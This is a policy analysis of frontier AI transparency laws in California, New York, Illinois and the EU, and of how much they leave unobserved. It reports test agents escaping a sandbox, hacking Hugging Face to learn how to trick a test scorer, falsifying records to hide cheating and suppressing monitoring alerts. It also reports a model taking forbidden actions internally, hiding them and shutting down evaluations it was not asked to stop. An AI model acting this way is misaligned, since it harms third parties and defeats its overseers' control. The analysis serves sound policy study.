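# What frontier AI transparency laws and codes leave unobserved

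## What frontier AI reporting laws and codes require

Frontier AI transparency rules are laws and codes of practice that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish information about severe risks or file it with a public authority. As of December 2026, four sets of these rules have been enacted: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), and the European Union AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, which a Code of Practice explains in detail. They apply to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The three state laws require developers to describe how they handle risk and report what they found, and developers can be fined for misleading statements. These laws do not set a score that a model must reach before release.

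### Why governments ask developers for evidence

Most of the evidence about a new model's risks starts out inside the company that developed it, which runs most of the tests, keeps the logs, and watches its own staff use the model before outsiders can. Governments have to decide what to do about those risks before harm has confirmed them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench a policy that does not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

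SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence. Companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims. The phrase for this approach, "trust but verify", comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

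The California Legislature also gave a more practical reason for the law. According to the findings in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". The law made this voluntary practice mandatory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the state proposals that became law were likewise close to what companies already did, while the most demanding ones failed.

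State laws on frontier AI do more to require disclosures than to verify them. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's bill lost a similar clause after fierce opposition. Only Illinois kept a yearly outside audit. California instead bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith), sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, and protects employees who report dangers.

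Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors defend SB 53 as a first step, but say California needs stronger means of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of them has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives SB 53 filings, which suggests that the pool of expertise is small.

### Whom and what the laws cover

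SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The final text of RAISE, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats these definitions almost word for word, but applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

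The risk in question is narrow. "Catastrophic risk" in the state laws means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
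- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The EU's rules are broader. A comparison of the four regimes by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, updated on 28 July 2026, puts the EU's threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The EU's AI Office can also exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. The Code of Practice adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

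California and New York define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company can therefore let its own engineers use a model every day, and let outside testers examine it, without legally deploying it. Use by the company's own engineers is usually called internal deployment, and the laws treat it separately.

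### The four channels

Information leaves a developer by four routes, and they differ a good deal in how much they carry and who gets to read it.

The frontier AI framework is a standing document in which a large developer explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, when it brings in outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages risk from internal use. The developer writes its own commitments but can be fined for breaking them. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe in detail how it "handles" them. METR considers New York's version more demanding, but Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference.

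Frontier developers must publish a transparency report each time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers have to include little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put this information in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model.

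The European counterpart, the Model Report, is longer and more detailed than the American transparency report, which is public apart from redactions. The developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office before the model enters the EU market. It has to describe the model's architecture and capabilities, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and set out the safeguards. The developer has to publish a summary only if, and only as far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for risks on this scale.

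Under the state laws, developers report risk from internal use separately, in a periodic summary to a state office. California requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York allows another schedule only if the office agrees to it. The word "any" limits this duty to assessments that exist. The developer must also describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and then follow that description. METR lists no such periodic summary under the EU Code.

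Developers must also report each "critical safety incident", a term the statutes define closely, to the state. On California's form, they give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public can file reports too, through a portal described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under the EU Code, developers must provide much more detail once an incident qualifies: a root cause analysis, the chain of events, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

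Set side by side, from the statutes and METR's comparison, the duties are these:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Developers of models above 10^25 operations for the EU market, with some discretion for the AI Office |
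| Framework | Standing duty, yearly review, changes out within 30 days. Public, with redactions | As in California, in more detail | Yearly update. Public | Due at least two weeks before launch; to the AI Office within five business days of completion. Public summary only where necessary |
| Report on a model | Due before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model. Public, with redactions | As in California | As in California | Due before the model enters the EU market, to the AI Office. Public summary only where necessary |
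| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule, to Cal OES. Confidential | Within 30 days of each quarter's end, or on an agreed schedule, to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Confidential | Regular summaries, to the state emergency management agency | No separate summary |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery, to Cal OES. Exempt from public-records law | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief, to the same office. Exempt from public-records law | Within 72 hours, to the emergency agency and the Attorney General | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to the AI Office |
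| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California | No separate deadline |

The European reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

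### What is in force in December 2026

Only California's law, SB 53, and the European rules are binding so far. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its reporting duties probably still stand as enacted, though the evidence does not rule out a small amendment. Governor Newsom's deadline for signing bills from the 2026 legislative session passed on 30 September. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* highlights new laws on children online, data brokers and automated decisions at work, none of which changes those duties. In November, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) still gave California's deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days.

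Developers have had to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model, or order a recall. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show by other means that it meets the Act.

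New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. On 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body inside the Department of Financial Services, will run the portal. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

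Illinois is on a slower timetable. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with internal-use summaries and incident reports going to the state's emergency agency, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, a split that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes.

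Which laws apply to an event in 2025 or 2026 depends on when each law took effect. A breach in July 2026 could fall under California's law or the EU's, but New York and Illinois did not require a report on it. No US state law of this kind was in force in 2025.

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI reporting. President Donald Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation preempts some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The government also has voluntary arrangements.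 An executive order of June 2026 lets companies give federal testers early access to their models, and six technology companies pledged internal monitoring and outside audits in a White House accord that September. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal regulations* describes the accord as a nonbinding pledge. Such arrangements may well produce evidence, but companies can legally decline to join them.

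Congress could still change these requirements in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and as introduced it would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the three state laws.

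On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reverses much of this. It would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one and preempt weaker ones. The full text had not been published by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the new version's chances in Congress, though Trump could veto it. On 2 December Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as still moving ahead in the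 absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

### Capability and propensity

All of these reports depend on what someone chose to measure. The two different things to measure in a model are its *capability*, which is what it can do when asked and given the right tools, and its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do, including things nobody asked for.

A driving test shows the difference between what people can do and what they will do. In forty minutes, an examiner can find out whether a learner is able to park, merge and keep to the speed limit. The examiner can't easily tell whether the same person will read messages at the wheel months later, because people drive differently beside an examiner. The test is still useful for checking ability.

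The state laws focus more on capability than propensity. They require developers' frameworks to set thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". They address propensity mainly by covering loss of control and, in one clause, models that circumvent oversight during internal use. The EU Code requires signatories to evaluate both a model's capabilities and its behavioural tendencies, to keep monitoring both after release, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected properties in their evaluations. How much this reveals in practice depends on which tendencies a developer thinks to look for.

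### Why a fact can stay unobserved

A developer can comply with all of these rules while the public, the state, or even the developer itself remains unaware of something important about its models. This can happen in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some facts fall outside every reporting duty. The model may have been trained with less computing power than the threshold, or the harm may fall short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. The rules may also leave out that kind of harm. The EU Code covers large-scale harmful manipulation, for example, but the state laws do not list it. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. Learning these facts requires a wider rule or a source outside the rules, because better compliance with the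 existing duties would not reveal them.

In other cases a duty exists but the report is not yet due. Developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so a model kept inside the company can go without one indefinitely. Developers file internal-use summaries in batches, and under New York's quarterly timetable, one that finishes an assessment on 2 January 2027 can file its summary as late as 30 April, nearly four months later. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they discover it. An earlier trigger or a shorter interval would reduce these delays but would also mean more filings about models that are still changing.

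Information may also be missing from a report because nobody measured it. Gluck observes that neither SB 53 nor RAISE prescribes particular tests, so it is unclear how much testing a developer must do to comply. METR reads Illinois's law as requiring risk assessments, because a developer cannot publish the results of an assessment it never made. That reading seems right, but it still leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. If the developer's framework omits a question, its transparency report can be truthful and complete without answering it. Earlier publication would not supply the answer if nobody has run the test needed to get it.

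The last possibility is that the fact reaches only a confidential summary. California requires Cal OES to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and exempts them from the state's public-records law. New York has similar protections. These protections are reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help a thief or a competitor. But the developer writes the summary, and the statutes do not require the developer to attach the underlying assessment, so even the official who reads the summary may be unable to check it. DIGIT may share summaries with other government bodies, where they remain exempt from disclosure. From 2028 it must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the law does not require that report to include anything from the internal-use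 summaries.

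## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the threshold for reporting an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents had been in force for six months, but the state office that receives the reports concluded that the breach did not qualify as one. The public learned of it because the two companies disclosed it themselves.

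### From an internal test to another company's servers

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the fullest account of the breach. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that should have had no route to the internet.

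Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which customers could already buy but which ran here with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5 percent. Greenblatt was one of three outside investigators, working for METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI allowed to study the agents' behaviour.

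OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both at about that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced it to the test but advised that the run need not be stopped.

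On 4 July the server failed under the agents' heavy use. Responders investigated the next day, found signs of the takeover, and shut the server down. They closed the routes they knew about, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the messages between agents were.

Agents were online again on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents that used a shared message board that week, and 700 that joined the attack. According to their written reasoning, they most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

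Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from AI tools that sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

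OpenAI made the connection less directly. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's research systems, a separate incident from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and OpenAI's name turned up in Hugging Face's records of the attack. OpenAI announced its role the next day. Identifying the connection therefore required evidence from both companies and happened a week after the intrusion had ended.

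### The four categories of critical safety incident

California's duty to report critical safety incidents also covers models used internally, so OpenAI's decision not to deploy the research model did not exempt the breach. The obstacle to mandatory reporting was the law's definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the New York and Illinois laws use an identical definition. They wrote the article for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in the week or so after OpenAI's announcement.

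AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition's four categories from the statute. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury". The agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, but even if they had stolen a model's weights, the theft would have counted only if it had killed or injured someone.

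Another category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The breach fell far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A further category is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but nobody was injured.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require actual harm. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and the way the model deceives must point to "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find each of these elements uncertain.

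They think the facts could be read as deception or not. The agents got past restrictions OpenAI had placed on them and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available to complete the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

The August reports partly answer that question. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to erase or falsify records of their work to hide their cheating from the scorer, and were explicit about this in their reasoning. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. OpenAI also found "little evidence" of attempts to mislead human reviewers, and Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

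The element now depends on whether deceiving an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI relies on the scorer to measure what its models can do, so a false score misleads the company. But the scorer's purpose is to mark a test, and fooling it does not obviously weaken the company's control over the model. The statute does not say that the deception must succeed. The case for reporting is stronger than it was in July, though a developer could still argue in good faith that this element is missing.

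The element about evaluations is easier. The law's exclusion covers only tests that set out to make a model deceive its developer, where deception is the expected result and the state would learn little from a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* claims that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach arguably meets this element, which seems the better reading of the text.

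They regard increased catastrophic risk as the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability makes a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, and fell far short of an event that kills 50 people. However, SB 53 counts an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's evasion of its developer's control among the forms a catastrophe could take. OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first announcement.

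The law's wording creates a further difficulty, because the model must have deceived its developer in a manner that demonstrates greater catastrophic risk. The breach was alarming because of the hacking, which the agents mostly did not disguise from OpenAI's staff. They did try to disguise cheating on a test, but that reveals much less about whether a model could cause a billion dollars of damage.

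Arnold and Llerena object to the rule's structure as well as its severity. A developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or signals greater danger, until someone has investigated it. An incident report is meant to start that investigation, but under this definition the duty to report applies only once the developer knows the answers.

If the breach had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after the company linked its agents to the breach. OpenAI had already published more on 21 July than California's brief form requires, so the state lost little by not receiving a report. The threshold matters more for incidents that companies do not disclose, and KQED noted in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how many there had been.

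### The same facts under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice sets a lower threshold. Signatories, including OpenAI, must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, even if no one died and losses were below a billion dollars. On any ordinary reading, a breach is serious if agents gain administrator-level access to part of another company's systems and take private code from it, whether or not the agents were deceptive.

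The harder issue in Europe is which model was involved, because the AI Act excludes models still in research or development. That exclusion seems to cover the research model that did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available. According to OpenAI's technical report, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one.

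The European duty to report therefore probably applied because of the model that accounted for only about a twentieth of the activity. OpenAI could dispute this by arguing that the model, whose safeguards it had reduced for the test, was not the version on the market. If the research model had acted alone, the Code might not have required a report, although the damage to Hugging Face would have been much the same.

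If the five days ran from 20 July, an initial report would have been due on 25 July, a week before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Such a report goes to the AI Office, and the Code does not require it to be published, so the Code gives the public no way to tell whether OpenAI filed one. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. The Code's reports would have given the AI Office much more information than California's form, including a root cause analysis. OpenAI voluntarily published much of that material on 26 August.

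### The hearing of 10 August

Two California Assembly committees had already scheduled a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the breach became public, as Jacqui Irwin, who chairs one of them, explained in her opening remarks (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic testified first, followed by a panel on the state's preparedness that included Cal OES, the state's emergency office.

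Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told the committees that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports his conclusion but not his reasoning. The background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarized the law for legislators in simplified form, as requiring developers to report incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The summary left out the deception category, the only one that could have applied.

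Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published the most relevant evidence, their findings on how the agents had tried to falsify records. His conclusion may still be right, since increased catastrophic risk remains hard to show.

A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That limit is reasonable, because AI companies suffer phishing, stolen laptops and software faults like other businesses. An office that received a report on each would have trouble spotting the few that contain new information about AI.

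The breach was different, though, because the company's own models were the attackers. The Legislature wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that incident reports should help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models and threaten the public. The Hugging Face breach fits that purpose well, but it does not meet the bill's definition of a reportable incident.

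Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't distinguish a company that has had no reportable incidents from one that has failed to report them.

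California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. According to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), the suit alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices, and seeks civil penalties and changes to the company's conduct. Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

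The complaint describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state can prove that, it will have nearly established the first element of the category that its emergency office found the breach did not meet. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Those agents may fit the category better than the July breach does, because they were subverting monitoring outside any test. It would still be necessary to show that they used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

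### Three proposals for catching such an event

Arnold and Llerena would replace the present conditions for reporting an incident with a test of whether the information is likely to change how officials or the public understand the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, events that point to advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and events that expose safety and security failures. Incidents involving loss of control or deception would qualify, but so could incidents involving neither.

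The attack on Hugging Face would easily qualify under the proposal. The takeover of OpenAI's own server, which responders found on 5 July, probably would too. The proposal would add most for earlier events like this one, because no other company had yet been harmed and so there was no victim to go public. OpenAI did not describe the episode publicly until August.

But a lower threshold would not have been enough to prevent the breach. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report on what responders found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, after the attack was over. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. Officials would then have had three days to understand a short statement about a server and persuade OpenAI to stop its tests. More realistically, the state would have had a record of the warnings and could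 have asked why testing resumed on 7 July.

This test would create uncertainty and paperwork, because a developer would have to guess what officials already know, and a cautious one might report almost everything. In response, Arnold and Llerena argue that a state agency should have the power to write and revise detailed rules, dropping types of event that have become familiar. They would keep reports in the widest category short and require more demanding disclosures only in narrower categories. For most incidents, the developer could send a brief notice first and a full account once the problem was under control, or could combine incidents in anonymised periodic reports.

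They also want the state to be able to investigate, because the most useful questions often emerge only after an event. They ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI at least partly answered the last two questions in its August report, but those answers are the company's own account, and METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

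Cal OES's defence has little force against this proposal, because the proposal would not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. State officials would learn nothing new about AI from a theft of OpenAI's customer records, so the company would have no reason to report it. The better objection is that "likely to change how officials understand the risks" is a vague basis for fines of up to $1 million, at least until an agency has written the rules.

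OpenAI made its own proposal in a LinkedIn post on 21 August, which Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes. The company wants SB 53 to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". It defines these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around internal controls.

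Monitoring of that kind might well have caught the July breach as it happened. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its coding product on a sample of the agents' work and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the wording Engadget quotes adds no duty to report anything to the state. Even if OpenAI's monitoring had detected the attack on 11 July, the definition of an incident would have been the same, and Cal OES could have reached the same conclusion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Hugging Face's chief executive had made a more direct demand on 3 August, for laws that force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

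The burden would fall mainly on developers. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established firms because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, but he added that the protections might still be necessary. The size of the burden would depend on whether the new duty covered every frontier developer or only those above $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53 does.

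Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised how OpenAI described its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from a developer.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, including SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. "I believe this incident would have been covered" by SB 1047, he told Mission Local, because the bill could have applied in several ways. His claim is plausible. One draft of the bill, on LegiPlex, would have required developers to report "each artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a model within the bill's scope to a new state body. That phrase would naturally include a model's attack on another company, but it would have needed a definition, and nobody can now test how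 a regulator would have applied it.

Beyond incident reports, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to hire outside auditors every year, and to maintain a way to shut a model down. Auditors who came once a year would not have noticed a three-day attack, but they might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment or asked why staff let the June run continue.

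In exchange, every covered developer would have had to pay for audits and certification. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill as a threat to the industry. Newsom objected for a different reason, warning in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection has little bearing on the July breach, which involved two frontier models from one of the largest developers. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53, the narrower law, was strong, but did not consider the work finished.

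### Prospects for an amendment, and the first yearly report

California probably has not changed its definition of an incident since enacting it. OpenAI asked for a change in the final days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that any could pass in time. It is unclear whether any legislator introduced a bill in response to the request.

A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's update mechanism requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". The department could presumably comment on that definition anyway, but only the Legislature could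 change it.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must anonymise and aggregate the information, and must not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. There are so few frontier developers that even a paragraph about one unusual incident could identify the company, so the office will have reason to be brief.

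The first edition could truthfully record no incidents. Snow's reading excludes the Hugging Face breach, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic and Meta models that came to light afterwards. The office may also review reports from members of the public, so an affected company or a researcher could report an event, but it would have to meet the same definition.

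A count of zero would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". That is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. No court has yet tested the claim, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, and says it has received little information about the incidents beyond the number.

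## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra: models used or tested before release

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, for six weeks before the company announced it. In a few dozen significant incidents, the model took reckless or forbidden actions inside the company, and in rare cases it hid what it had done. Anthropic published this on 7 April 2026, when it gave the model to a group of outside partners. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra but decided not to release it, so no state law required a public report on it. The two cases show how much the public record depends on whether anyone outside the company receives the model.

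### Six weeks of internal use

While Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic saw signs that it would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worried about damage to its own infrastructure. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before allowing widespread internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review included checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

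Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview widely. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, lists research, model training, security and safeguards among the model's uses, some of them without frequent human involvement. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic concedes that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing, which include undermining safety research and planting weaknesses in code.

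In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a closed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In other incidents, early versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and put an employee's internal code on a public site. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations that anyone at the company was running.

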